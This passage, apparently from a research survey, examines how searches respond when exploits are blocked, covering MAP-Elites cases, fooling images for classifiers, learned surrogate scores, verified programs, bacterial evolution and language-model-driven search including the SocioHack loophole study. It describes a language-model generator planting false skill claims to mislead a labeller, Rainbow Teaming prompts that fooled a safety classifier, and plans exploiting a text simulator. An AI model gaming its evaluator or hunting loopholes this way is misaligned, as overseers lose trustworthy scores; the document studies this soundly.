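Fioravanzo and Iacca suggest that the search devotes too much effort to infeasible candidates. This is likely because, with four inequality constraints, only one of the grid's 625 cells is feasible. If every cell is full, only one parent in 625 comes from the feasible region, compared with half in the two-archive version. The feasible cell also holds only one solution, so an experimenter who wants a varied set of feasible replacements needs a different descriptor.

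### Five cases

In three published cases, MAP-Elites or a related algorithm found a way around a restriction on a robot's body or movement. In two others, the search produced results that the evaluation program scored incorrectly.

The six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows was part of a project to help damaged robots recover. MAP-Elites first built a large collection of gaits in simulation, and a robot with a broken leg then tried some of them until it found one that worked, in less than two minutes. A gait could fill the cell for zero contact only if the robot's feet never touched the ground, though nobody had otherwise forbidden it to use them. Lehman and colleagues add that the simulator ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial to concentrate on the steady gait, so the robot could start upright, turn over and still count as never having touched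 the ground with its feet. A designer could rule out elbow walking by forbidding contact by any part except the feet, but the cell would then stay empty unless the robot learned to roll or hop in some unforeseen way.

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The arm learned to push the box, grasp it, and throw it into a basket. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close. MAP-Elites then found movements that swept the gripper into the box hard enough to force the fingers apart. The fingers held the box firmly, so the arm could again carry it to a wide range of positions.

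Of the five cases, this is the closest to near redirection. The researchers blocked one way of grasping, and the search found another. Making the box too wide for the fingers would have stopped both. But grasping was a legitimate solution in the first experiment, so the case shows that a blocked strategy can return in a similar form, not that a blocked exploit can.

Batra and colleagues removed a constraint, the rule that ended a trial when the torso dropped too low. Their descriptor was also the share of time that each foot touched the ground, and they too had assumed that values near zero were out of reach. Without the rule, the humanoid slid on its hips, which showed that the rule had kept a whole region of the archive empty. Dharna and colleagues point out how closely this result resembles the elbow walk, although one search used reinforcement learning and the other used evolution. The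 similarity suggests that this kind of solution comes more from the physics and the descriptor than from the search algorithm. Banning hip contact specifically would then have directly tested a narrow patch against a broad one.

ACES, built by Pourcel and colleagues, uses one language model to write programming puzzles and a second to label the skills each puzzle requires. The labels are the descriptor, and the aim is to fill an archive with every combination of ten skills. In one experiment, the archive started with only three puzzles. The generator began to put long comments at the top of its code that listed advanced skills, such as tree traversal, as requirements when the code was simple and unrelated. The labeller copied these skills into its labels, and mislabelled puzzles filled most of the archive.

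This exploit targets the descriptor instead of the score. An empty cell accepts any valid candidate, so a false descriptor can be as useful as a high score. Dharna and colleagues fixed the problem by showing the labeller only the solution's code, without the generator's description. The patch is broad because every false claim depended on that description. Misleading names in the code could in principle have the same effect, but the researchers don't report this happening.

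Rainbow Teaming tests language models by using MAP-Elites to search for prompts that cause them to give unsafe answers. At first, the fitness function was the probability that a classifier assigned to an answer being unsafe. The search found prompts so unlike ordinary text that the classifier began to label safe answers unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't produce unsafe answers. The team replaced the classifier's score with a judge that compares candidates with each other. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the judge was more resilient to this kind of exploit. The change therefore counts as an improvement, but it may not have stopped the exploits entirely.

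### Does an archive help the next patch or the next exploit?

An archive can show what many high-scoring solutions have in common, which an experimenter needs to know to write a broad patch. In the case of the misled scorer, an archive full of ineffective prompts points to a fault in the scorer, while a single one might look like a fluke. The archive also keeps the variants that a narrow patch misses, and each of them can produce offspring.

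Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck (2019), in *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity*, measured something close to this second effect in a maze with three exits from its inner ring. MAP-Elites first filled a 900-cell archive with short paths to different places in the maze. A simulated user then selected the paths that used one exit and rejected the others. The researchers penalised candidates that resembled the rejected paths and ran the search again for 4,096 rounds. They also tried reseeding, which meant deleting the rejected paths and restarting the search from the selected ones. Each candidate was a list of points on a path in one version of the task, and a neural network with 92 weights that steered a robot in the other.

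| Method | Unwanted exits, listed paths | Unwanted exits, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66% | 66% |
| Penalty only | 39% | 39% |
| Reseeding only | 18% | 52% |
| Both | 7% | 36% |

For the listed paths, the old archive was a large part of the problem. Adding reseeding to the penalty cut the unwanted share from 39 to 7 percent. Hagg and colleagues explain that without reseeding, the search picks rejected solutions as parents as often as selected ones. For the neural networks, reseeding added almost nothing to the penalty, because a tiny change in the weights can send a robot through a different exit, and the descendants of acceptable controllers quickly produced the unwanted behaviour again. An experimenter who patches an exploit should therefore probably clear it out of the archive, but can't expect this to help much when small mutations cause large changes in behaviour.

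These figures probably overstate how well an exploit would survive a strict ban, because the penalty only lowered scores, and Hagg and colleagues deliberately let a penalised solution keep its cell if nothing better turned up. However, the unwanted paths were good routes, and they were no better than the wanted ones because the maze was symmetrical. An exploit usually scores higher than the intended solution, which would make it harder to remove.

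No published study seems to have forbidden an exploit in MAP-Elites and measured what replaced it. The closest is *Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries* (2019). The researchers evolved 30-card decks for an online card game, covering six combinations of character and playing style, and scored each deck over 200 simulated games. The descriptors were the average mana cost of a deck's cards and how much that cost varied. The researchers then searched the archives for cards that most elites shared, weakened six of them, strengthened a less common one, and ran MAP-Elites again.

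Four of the six weakened cards became much rarer in the decks that had relied on them. Sunwalker, for instance, fell from 99 percent of the decks for one combination to 28.8 percent. In another combination, where two cheap cards had lost their advantage, the unchanged card Flesheating Ghoul rose from at most 25 percent of decks to all of them. The researchers suggest that it replaced one of the cheap cards. This resembles near redirection, since the decks still depended on cheap creatures.

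The other two weakened cards became more common. Explosive Shot's mana cost increased, yet its share rose from 70 to 83 percent in one type of deck, and it became common in another. The researchers suggest that the computer player may have benefited from being forced to hold the card until later in the game, or that the higher mana cost may have moved decks containing the card into cells with weaker competition, since mana cost was part of the descriptor. If the second explanation is right, a patch can help what it is meant to suppress by changing where it sits in the archive.

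The card experiment can't show how often exploits return, because strong cards are not exploits, the researchers weakened them without banning them, and they changed seven cards at once. The researchers also say that claims about individual cards may need more runs. To separate the effect of the archive from the effect of the scores, an experimenter would have to forbid a known exploit, then continue some runs from the old archive, rescored under the new rule, and start others from an empty archive. If near variants of the exploit won only in the runs that kept the old archive, the archive would be the cause. If they won in both sets of runs, their scores would be the more likely cause.

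## Experiments that block a solution and rerun the search

Other teams have run cleaner experiments than the Hearthstone card changes. They block the solution that a search favours, rerun the search and count the solutions it finds instead. Their searches produced images that a classifier mislabels, card decks that a learned score overrates, computer programs, and mutant bacteria. Only the images and decks are exploits. The rejected programs are wrong and the bacteria do solve their problem, but both still show how a search responds when a solution is blocked.

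### Images that fool a classifier

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and gives a confidence, from 0 to 100 percent, for each label it has learned. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used these confidences as a fitness function in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their MAP-Elites archive had one cell per label, and a mutated image replaced the image in any cell where it received a higher confidence for that cell's label.

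The researchers had some reason to hope that evolution would produce recognisable pictures. Each image came from a small network that turns a pixel's position into a colour, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated patterns. People had bred pictures from the same kind of network on the website PicBreeder, and a classifier often gave those pictures sensible labels. But evolution mostly produced abstract patterns. The winning "baseball", for example, was red stitching on a white background. The classifier labelled many such images with over 99 percent confidence, although a person could not have named them. To win, an image needs only the features that distinguish its label from the others, so the "baseball" could leave out everything else about a baseball.

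The team first tried to patch LeNet, a classifier trained on 60,000 handwritten digits. After 200 generations of evolution, LeNet classified the evolved images with a median confidence of 99.99 percent. The team took 6,000 images from 300 evolutionary runs, half from the first generation and half from the last, and added them to the training set under an eleventh label for fooling images. They then trained a new classifier and ran evolution against it. They added 1,000 of the new fooling images to the training set, trained another classifier, and repeated the process until they had 15 classifiers, including the original. The medians below come from 30 evolutionary runs against each classifier.

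| Classifier | Median confidence | Classifier | Median confidence | Classifier | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 99.99% | 6 | 99.68% | 11 | 98.62% |
| 2 | 97.42% | 7 | 76.13% | 12 | 99.97% |
| 3 | 99.83% | 8 | 99.96% | 13 | 99.93% |
| 4 | 72.52% | 9 | 99.51% | 14 | 99.15% |
| 5 | 97.55% | 10 | 99.48% | 15 | 99.15% |

For 12 of the 14 retrained classifiers, the median stayed above 97 percent. It dropped to 73 percent for the fourth and 76 percent for the seventh, and an experimenter who had stopped at either point might have thought the patches were starting to work. By the end, 19,000 of the 79,000 training images were fooling images. The patches didn't stop the exploit, though the error rate on real digits stayed close to 1 percent throughout.

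The same method worked much better on AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs with 1,000 labels. After 5,000 generations, the evolved images had reached a median confidence of 88.1 percent. The team added 9,000 fooling images under a new label, about seven times as many as an ordinary label had, and retrained the classifier once. When they ran evolution again, the median was 11.7 percent.

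Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a classifier can tell the evolved patterns from photographs more easily than from digits. To find out what the retrained classifier had learned, they tested it on 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder. Its training data had included no pictures like these, but it gave 45 of them the new label. It had apparently learned to detect the style of the images these small networks produce, so the patch covered more than the 9,000 images the team had supplied.

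The block was so broad that it also covered the intended solutions. The retrained classifier rejected most of the 70 PicBreeder images, which were recognisable pictures of the kind the team had hoped to evolve. The low median is therefore a case of "no good solution found", not closure. It would still be a success for someone who only wants to protect a classifier from fooling images.

The success also depended on how many fooling images the team used. They report that retraining prevented fooling on ImageNet only when the new label had far more images than the others. Over-representing the fooling images didn't help with digits.

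### Later attempts to stop the fooling

More than a decade later, retraining failed on the same kind of classifier. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment in *SPOOF* with AlexNet and two newer classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They used three searches. The first evolved pattern-drawing networks, as in the original experiment, and the second evolved individual pixels. The third, called SPOOF, started from a black image, changed one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and kept each change that raised the classifier's confidence. The table gives the median confidence across all 1,000 labels before and after retraining.

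| Classifier | Pattern-drawing networks | Individual pixels | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% | 96.85% → 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 98.02% → 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Retraining sharply reduced the median in only one of the nine comparisons. The SPOOF column is somewhat unfair to the retrained classifiers, because Gupta and colleagues allowed 150,000 attempts per label against them and 50,000 against the originals. The other two searches had the same limit before and after retraining. For AlexNet and the pattern-drawing networks, the median fell by 7 percentage points, whereas it fell by 76 in the 2014 experiment. Differences in the retraining may explain why the results differ, since the earlier result depended on the mix of images in the training set.

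Gupta and colleagues also show how much a search's budget matters. In 2014, evolving individual pixels had reached a median confidence of only 21.59 percent on AlexNet, so this kind of exploit looked rare. Gupta and colleagues got a similar median, 25.89 percent, with the original settings, but it rose to 99.91 percent against the same classifier when they gave the search about six times as many evaluations. The 11.7 percent after the 2014 patch also came from a search of fixed length, so it may also rise with more evaluations.

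New fooling images probably keep appearing because of how classifiers divide image space. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns the boundaries between labels, so each label gets a region far larger than the part its training images occupy. An image deep inside such a region can receive a high confidence score without resembling any training image. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that the confidence of a common type of neural network can become arbitrarily high far from its training data. This doesn't directly guarantee fooling images, because pixel values are bounded, but it points to the same weakness.

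A list of bad images leaves most of that space uncovered. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, also add an extra label. They design its score to overtake all the others as an input moves away from the training data, instead of relying on examples to teach the classifier where the label applies. They prove that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. The patch is broad, but the proof doesn't cover inputs closer to the data.

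A narrow and a broad patch also had different effects on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) evolved a single image that CLIP matched to the titles of ten famous paintings about as well as the paintings themselves, or better. The narrow patch, retraining the model to resist such images, stopped the existing ones from working, but a new search found others that did. The researchers traced the weakness to a gap between how the model represents images and how it represents text. The broad patch, reducing this gap, made the fooling images less effective.

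After each patch in the digit experiment, the evolved images still relied on the same weakness, high confidence for images unlike any real digit. This near redirection continued through 14 patches, many more than in any of the case reports.

### Correcting a learned score

In the fooling-image experiments, the classifier provided the score, and the researchers patched it by adding the exploits to its training data. Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2021) built a similar correction into the search itself in *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding*. Scoring one deck properly takes 200 simulated games, so they trained a neural network to predict the results from the list of cards and let MAP-Elites use the predictions. Such a stand-in for a slow score is called a surrogate model. It is fast, but the search can exploit its errors by finding decks that the network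 wrongly rates as strong.

The program works as follows:

1. Build 100 random decks, play 200 games with each, and train the network on the results.
2. Run MAP-Elites for a million iterations, using the network's predictions in place of games.
3. Play 200 games with every deck in the resulting archive.
4. Add the true results to the training data, and put each deck into a second, permanent archive according to its true results.
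5. Retrain the network, empty the temporary archive and return to step 2, until the program has tested 10,000 decks.

Step 2 tends to find decks that the network overrates, especially at first, when its training data contains only random decks. Step 3 exposes these errors, and retraining corrects them. Nobody needs to look at the decks or work out why the network was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared this online version with an offline one, whose network they trained on 10,000 random decks and then left fixed. They also tested MAP-Elites with no surrogate, and an online version with a linear model instead of the neural network. They ran each method five times. In the table, the health lead is the average difference between the two players' health at the end of a game, and the total score is the sum of the health leads of all the decks in the permanent archive.

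| Method | Best health lead | Best win rate | Cells filled | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites alone | 15.72 | 90.6% | 14.36% | 136.89 |
| Neural network, offline | 18.69 | 97.1% | 21.64% | 194.94 |
| Linear model, online | 20.07 | 96.2% | 27.89% | 276.23 |
| Neural network, online | 22.30 | 98.4% | 31.86% | 338.52 |

The online network's total score was 74 percent higher than the offline network's. Even the online linear model did better than the offline neural network on every measure except the win rate, so feeding back the true results seems to have mattered more than a sophisticated model. The three surrogate methods' best win rates were all close to the maximum and did not differ significantly.

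The corrections also carried over to new searches. Zhang and colleagues froze the network from the end of an online run and used it to guide another search, which did better than an online run that started from scratch. A fresh network trained on the data from a complete online run worked equally well, but one trained on random decks did much worse. The useful training examples were the decks that the search had proposed, including those that had exploited the network's errors.

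The network was still inaccurate at the end of a run. When Zhang and colleagues ran MAP-Elites on the final network and then played real games with the decks it proposed, only 44 percent of the decks kept a place in the archive, and 3 percent landed in the predicted cell. Predictions of the health lead, which can range from −30 to 30, were typically off by about 4 points. These errors did little damage because the permanent archive recorded only results from real games, so an overrated deck wasted 200 games but could not displace a deck that performed better.

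In the game simulator experiment, a strong deck scores higher than a weak one once the network has corrected its prediction, so the search favors strong decks. A real handwritten digit has no such advantage in the digit experiment, because a fooling image can already reach 99.99 percent confidence. Correcting the score of one deck can also change the predictions for every deck that shares some of its cards. The estimate that the number of patches grows exponentially with the number of dimensions assumes instead that each patch removes one small ball.

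The experiment doesn't show how quickly the exploits disappeared, because Zhang and colleagues did not report how many overrated decks appeared in each round. They explain the results by saying that the network gradually improved during the search, but they did not measure that improvement.

### Programs with a complete specification

Genetic programming evolves computer programs and usually scores them on tests, the kind of score GenProg exploited with its empty list. Błądek, Krawiec and Swan (2018) developed a version called counterexample-driven genetic programming, which starts from a formal specification, a precise statement of what a correct program must do. When an evolved program passes enough of the current tests, an automatic solver looks for an input on which the program violates the specification. If the solver finds one, the search adds it as a new test. If it proves that no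 such input exists, the program is correct and the search stops.

Suppose the task is to return the larger of two whole numbers, a and b. The specification is that the result must be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. A search might then go like this:

| Candidate program | Counterexample (a, b) | Program's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return a | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Return b | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
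| Return a + b | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Return 1 | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| If a > b, return a; otherwise return b | none | | |

The second candidate is a close variant of the first. The fourth ignores both inputs and passes because the correct answer to all three tests so far happens to be 1. Each new test is a narrow patch that checks a single input, but it rejects every program that gets that input wrong. It also never rejects a correct program, whereas a ban on everything near an exploit may block the intended solution.

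Patching can end here because the solver has a definition of correctness and can check every possible input. Błądek, Krawiec and Swan applied the method to 24 problems in integer arithmetic and text manipulation, and report that it reliably produced programs with a proof of correctness. Evolution may never find a correct program for some problems, but the method will not accept a wrong one. The rules against separate loops in the five-city route worked for the same reason.

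The specification has to be complete, however. If it requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, the solver will prove that a program returning an empty list is correct. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. A formal proof therefore moves the risk of an exploit from the tests to the specification.

### Wrinkled bacteria

Test-tube evolution provides hundreds of independent reruns from the same starting point with the usual solution removed, which is rare in computer experiments. In an undisturbed tube of broth, the common soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* uses up the oxygen everywhere except near the surface, and mutants that can form a floating mat there outgrow the rest. Biologists call the most successful mutants wrinkly spreaders, after the look of their colonies.

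The mutations behind this trait activate an enzyme that makes a signalling molecule. This molecule causes the cells to overproduce cellulose, which glues the mat together. The bacterium has genes for 39 enzymes that probably make this molecule, but when biologists traced the mutations in 26 independent wrinkly spreaders, they found all of them in three genetic pathways.

In *Experimental evolution reveals hidden diversity in evolutionary pathways*, Lind, Farr and Rainey (2015) deleted all three pathways and started 200 separate cultures. The deletions did not harm the bacteria's growth. After six days, 91 of the cultures contained wrinkly spreaders. When the pathways are intact, every culture contains wrinkly spreaders within three days. Sequencing one mutant from each of the 91 cultures revealed 13 new routes to the trait. Ten needed a single mutation, and the other three needed two or three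 mutations.

The team also put representative mutations into the original strain, and the single mutations produced the trait there too. These routes had therefore been available before the deletions. In Eurisko's second tournament, by contrast, the rule changes opened new loopholes.

The new mutants were nearly as fit as the old ones. Lind and colleagues rebuilt 13 single-mutation types, some of which shared a route, and all of them invaded a population of the original strain. In direct competition with one of the fittest common types, seven did significantly worse, one did better, and five showed no significant difference. The team concluded that low fitness could not explain why the new routes are normally so rare.

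How often each route appeared depended on how many different mutations could open it. Mutations that break a gene are more common than mutations that improve it. In the usual pathways, other parts of the system inhibit the enzyme, and many different mutations can stop them from doing so. The most common new route, which accounted for 43 of the 91 mutants, used an enzyme that inhibits itself, but only mutations within a stretch of about 117 DNA letters would remove that inhibition without also disabling the enzyme. Other routes required a mutation that made a gene more active or fused it to a neighbouring gene, and these kinds of mutation were 5 to 40 times rarer per gene. The rarest single-mutation routes needed a change to one particular DNA letter.

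The new route found most often was not the best one. All four rebuilt mutants that used it did worse than the common type in direct competition. So the search mostly found the alternative that was easiest to reach, although fitter ones existed. Yudkowsky's argument is about the highest-scoring option left, but when many options score similarly, the outcome depends largely on how often the search comes across each one.

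### How rare the hidden routes are

The share of successful cultures fell from 100 percent to 46 percent, but this drop greatly understates how rare the new routes are. A culture contains more than ten billion cells, so a common solution can arise many times in a culture that still counts as only one success.

Lind, Libby and colleagues (2019) measured the mutation rates more directly in *Predicting mutational routes to new adaptive phenotypes*. They linked the cellulose genes to a gene for antibiotic resistance, so that only wrinkly spreaders would survive the antibiotic. They then grew the bacteria in shaken tubes, where the trait gives no advantage, and counted the survivors. The original strain produced wrinkly spreaders at a rate of 11.2 per billion cells. Strains with only one of the usual pathways produced them at rates of 6.5, 3.7 and 0.74 per billion, which add up to about 11. This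 leaves almost nothing for all the other routes combined, too little to measure reliably by subtraction.

The team also traced the mutations in 109 of the mutants and found that four, or nearly 4 percent, used one of the rare routes. Most of the mutants came from strains with only one usual pathway left, which makes the rare routes look more common than they are in the original strain. Pentz, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Extending evolutionary forecasts across bacterial species*, put the share of the three usual pathways at about 99 percent. If all the other routes together make up the remaining 1 percent, a route that appeared only once among the 91 mutants would account for roughly one wrinkly spreader in 9,000 in the original strain.

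Pentz and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a related species, *Pseudomonas syringae*, which has only two of the three usual pathways. In 100 cultures of the unaltered strain, they found 32 wrinkly spreaders. Thirty had mutations in the usual pathways, and the other two had mutations that increased the activity of the same little-studied enzyme gene. When the team deleted both pathways and repeated the experiment, they found four more mutants, all of which used that gene. The replacement had therefore already appeared in the original run, so an experimenter about to patch an exploit could look for possible replacements among the less common winners in the unpatched runs.

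All the new single-mutation routes in *P. fluorescens* activate another enzyme of the same family and lead to extra cellulose. They count as near redirection if a single change could disable both the old routes and the new ones. Preventing the cells from making the signalling molecule would probably do this. Removing the cellulose genes might not be enough, because Pentz and colleagues found that wrinkly spreaders of their two species were about as fit after losing the genes for their main sticky substance.

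### Bacteria that recover the ability to swim

Another experiment with *P. fluorescens* blocked solutions one after another. The bacterium swims with rotating filaments called flagella, and the protein FleQ switches on the genes that build them. Biologists deleted the gene for FleQ and stopped the bacteria from making a slippery substance that can help them spread. They placed the bacteria on soft agar, where a colony that can't move soon exhausts the food around it. In earlier experiments, the bacteria almost always recovered by using a related protein, NtrC, to switch on the flagellar genes.

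Shepherd, Pierce and Taylor (2023), in *Evolutionary innovation through transcription factor rewiring in microbes*, deleted the gene for NtrC as well as the one for FleQ. When only FleQ was missing, all 22 lines of bacteria recovered the ability to swim, after an average of 4.2 days. When both proteins were missing, only 15 of 160 lines (9.4 percent) recovered it during the six-week experiment, after an average of 18.7 days. All 15 had mutations in the same gene, and these mutations activated PFLU1132, a third member of the protein family. Eleven of the 15 had the same small deletion.

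The average of 18.7 days understates the delay because it leaves out the 145 lines that never recovered. If each line had the same chance of success every day, 15 successes in 160 lines over 42 days would imply an average wait of more than a year. This figure is rough because the chance surely changes as the food runs out, but the block slowed the search by much more than a factor of four or five.

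The new solution was also worse. Bacteria with the most common mutation swam 31% as far as the usual mutants, though they grew better in ordinary broth. Improving movement was easier than recovering it in the first place. After another 2.2 days on average, lines that had recovered some movement gained a second mutation that made them faster, which began to close the gap.

Shepherd and colleagues attribute the preference for NtrC to how easily a mutation can repurpose it. A protein of this kind switches on genes it does not normally control only when it is highly active and abundant. NtrC increases its own production, so one mutation that removes the brake on this loop achieves both. PFLU1132 needs several mutations to get the same effect. The third mutant route worked even when NtrC was present, so the bacteria had not used it only because the usual route was easier to find.

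The team then deleted PFLU1132 too, and none of 192 lines recovered within six weeks. The protein family has 22 members, so other routes may still exist. A route that worked in 1 percent of lines would have a 15 percent chance of not appearing in any of the 192. Still, in a search of this size, the series ended after three deletions.

FleQ, NtrC and PFLU1132 are related proteins that switch on the same flagellar genes, so removing those genes would disable all three. The experiment therefore produced near redirection twice and then no good solution. Success fell from every line to about one line in ten, and then to none.

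### Breadth, redirection and cost

| Experiment | What the researchers blocked | Breadth | What followed | Cost to the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | Up to 19,000 fooling images | Narrow | Near redirection | Median confidence still 99.15% at the end |
| AlexNet, 2014 | 9,000 fooling images, and in effect a drawing style | Broad | No good solution found | Median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7% |
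| Hearthstone decks | Errors in a learned score | Broad in combination | Mostly closure | 200 games for each proposed deck |
| Verified programs | Each input that exposed an error | Broad in combination | Closure when evolution finds a correct program | A solver check for each promising program |
| Wrinkly spreaders | Three pathways out of many | Narrow | Near redirection | Success in 46% of cultures in six days, down from all in three |
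| Swimming, without NtrC | One more protein of a family | Narrow | Near redirection | Success in 9.4% of lines, and slower swimming |
| Swimming, without NtrC and PFLU1132 | Two more proteins of the family | Narrow | No good solution found | No success in 192 lines |

The number of solutions that a block removes is a poor measure of its breadth. The three deleted pathways account for about 99 percent of the wrinkly spreaders that normally appear, but the deletion left most of the related enzymes in place, and any of several could do the same job. Blocking the 19,000 fooling images also did not remove the underlying weakness.

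None of these experiments produced a clear case of far redirection, although two of the case reports did. This is partly because of the methods used. Lind and colleagues counted wrinkled colonies, so they might not have counted a mutant that stayed at the surface in some other way. In the swimming experiment, the team had removed another way of spreading in advance. To find out whether a patched search has moved to a different mechanism, an experimenter has to examine every high scorer, including those that look nothing like the old exploit.

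In the experiments with bacteria, blocking the usual routes to the wrinkled trait greatly reduced the frequency of success but barely reduced its quality, while blocking NtrC reduced both. If the blocked solution is an exploit, a patch that only makes success rarer gives weak protection, because a larger search can make up for the rarity. At the measured mutation rates, a culture of a hundred million cells would produce about one wrinkly spreader by the usual routes, but only about one such culture in a hundred would produce one by the hidden routes. An experimenter who deleted the three pathways and tested a few small cultures would probably conclude that the trait had gone, but a culture of ten billion cells would produce about one mutant by the hidden routes on average.

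## Patching in evolutionary search driven by language models

The bacteria found only replacements one to three mutations away. A language model, the kind of AI system that writes text and code, can rewrite a whole candidate in one step. Since about 2022, researchers have used such models in place of random mutation, mostly to evolve computer programs. A language model can also read a ban written in English, so it could respond to the meaning of a patch as well as to its effect on the score.

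### How a language model replaces mutation

The researcher supplies a starting program and a fixed scoring program, often called a harness. In each round, the search selects a few earlier programs that scored well, puts them into a prompt with a description of the task, and asks the model for a better version. The harness runs and scores the new program, and the search stores it so that it may be used in a later prompt.

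*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives an example from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system of this type. The task is to place circles to maximise their radius. The model rewrites a function that proposes the centres, and the harness calculates the radius and returns it as the score. Nothing in the loop depends on geometry, so a mathematician must ensure that the score reflects the intended problem.

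A conventional mutation changes a few numbers in a controller or a line or two of code. Turning a slow sorting program into a fast one with a different design requires changing many lines at once, because a half-converted program doesn't work and selection discards it. A language model has been trained on many programs of both designs and can write the new one in full. Dharna and colleagues describe such edits as structural changes that explore whole functional concepts.

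Long steps remove one of the two reasons for near redirection, because a search that can jump across the valley in the earlier worked example doesn't have to get stuck at the edge of a patch. But if the best permitted candidate is a close variant of the exploit, longer steps only help the search find it sooner.

The prompt also tends to shorten the steps. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) show the model up to five working programs, sorted from slowest to fastest, and ask it to improve them. They use several models and add varied suggestions to make the results more diverse. Without such measures, a model shown five programs that use the same trick may well use it again.

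### Written patches in simulated rule systems

The largest test of repeated patching with language models is SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations, removed amendments that had closed known loopholes, and used those amendments as an answer key. Another 20 contain planted loopholes in realistic institutions. The last 20 move these loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, so that the model can't rely on its knowledge of real institutions.

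The main experiment used reinforcement learning. Each round had five steps:

1. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules, the way outcomes earn points, and every patch so far. It then wrote six plans. Nobody asked it to look for loopholes.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the results. It matched each plan to actions on a hidden list, worked out their consequences from hidden rules, and added up the points.
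3. A plan that violated a patch earned no reward. A permitted plan earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the permitted plans.
4. Training adjusted the first model to make plans with above-average rewards more likely.
5. Gemini wrote a new rule against each loophole that had succeeded, and the program added it to the list of patches.

A standard run had ten rounds, or 60 plans. Giving violators no reward resembles the death penalty in conventional evolutionary search.

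Liu and colleagues compared this with three methods that don't change the model. EvoPrompt, a population search, starts with plans sampled from the model, chooses two parents in proportion to their fitness, asks a language model to combine and mutate them, and keeps the highest scorers. IterPrompt repeatedly asks the same model for plans and shows it the growing patch list. Best-of-N samples all 60 plans at once, with no patches.

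The table gives results for the 32 historical systems. Recall is the share of real amendments that address a loophole in at least one of the plans. Precision is the share of plans that match an amendment.

| Method | Use of the patch list | Recall, first plan | Recall, all plans | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | In the prompt and the score | 44.37% | 61.25% | 90.85% |
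| EvoPrompt | In the score only | 43.44% | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| IterPrompt | In the prompt | 31.87% | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Best-of-N | None | 33.75% | 53.75% | 84.34% |

Reinforcement learning found the most amendments, but patching explains less of its recall than the totals suggest. Its first successful plan ("First plan"), found before the run had added any patch, already matched 44 percent of the amendments. At most 17 percentage points of its recall therefore came after patching began, compared with at most 10 for EvoPrompt. One plan can match many amendments. For a system about airline fares, one combined hidden-city tickets, hand luggage only and several other tricks, and matched nine of the ten amendments.

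EvoPrompt did no better overall than Best-of-N, which ran without patches. Reinforcement learning also no longer led on the other systems. On the realistic systems with planted loopholes, its recall was 51.95 percent, compared with 52.39 percent for EvoPrompt. In the invented worlds, it was 52.10 percent, compared with 59.49 percent for EvoPrompt and 60.60 percent for Best-of-N. Liu and colleagues explain that the weaknesses in these systems cluster around the planted loophole, so little is left to find once a search has reached it.

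They attribute the advantage on real regulations to the changes in the model's weights. The comparison with IterPrompt supports this, since IterPrompt was given the same growing list and had the lowest recall. But EvoPrompt differs from reinforcement learning in two ways, because it leaves the weights unchanged and its crossover and mutation prompts, as published, don't include the patches. A population search with the patches in its prompts might do better, but the study did not include one.

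EvoPrompt may have the same problem as a MAP-Elites archive that isn't rescored after a patch. Its published procedure scores each new plan against the current patches but has no step for rescoring older plans.

### How well the loopholes survived

Liu and colleagues also had Gemini estimate the smallest number of independent rules needed to close each loophole, as a measure of how hard it was to close. The averages for reinforcement learning and EvoPrompt were similar.

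A second test pooled the plans from all the methods and ran five rounds of patching. In each round, a new rule closed the most common loophole among the surviving plans, and Gemini judged which plans still worked. Plans from reinforcement learning survived much longer. Many EvoPrompt plans that had looked independent failed together after a few shared patches, which suggests they were variants of the same trick.

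This test measures how many existing exploits each patch covers. It doesn't show how a search responds to a patch, because the plans were fixed and no method could adapt to the new rules. EvoPrompt's plans were also less realistic than those from reinforcement learning. On the historical systems, Gemini rated their feasibility at 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 2.80 for reinforcement learning, but rated the harm they would do higher, at 2.95 against 1.93. Liu and colleagues attribute this to invented institutional details. A plan that assumes a convenient but nonexistent office may score well in a simulator that reads text, so some of what EvoPrompt evolved may have exploited the simulator.

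### A hundred rounds of patching

Liu and colleagues extended reinforcement learning from ten rounds to 100 for five of the historical systems. These runs are among the longest recorded series of patches.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round | Amendments matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
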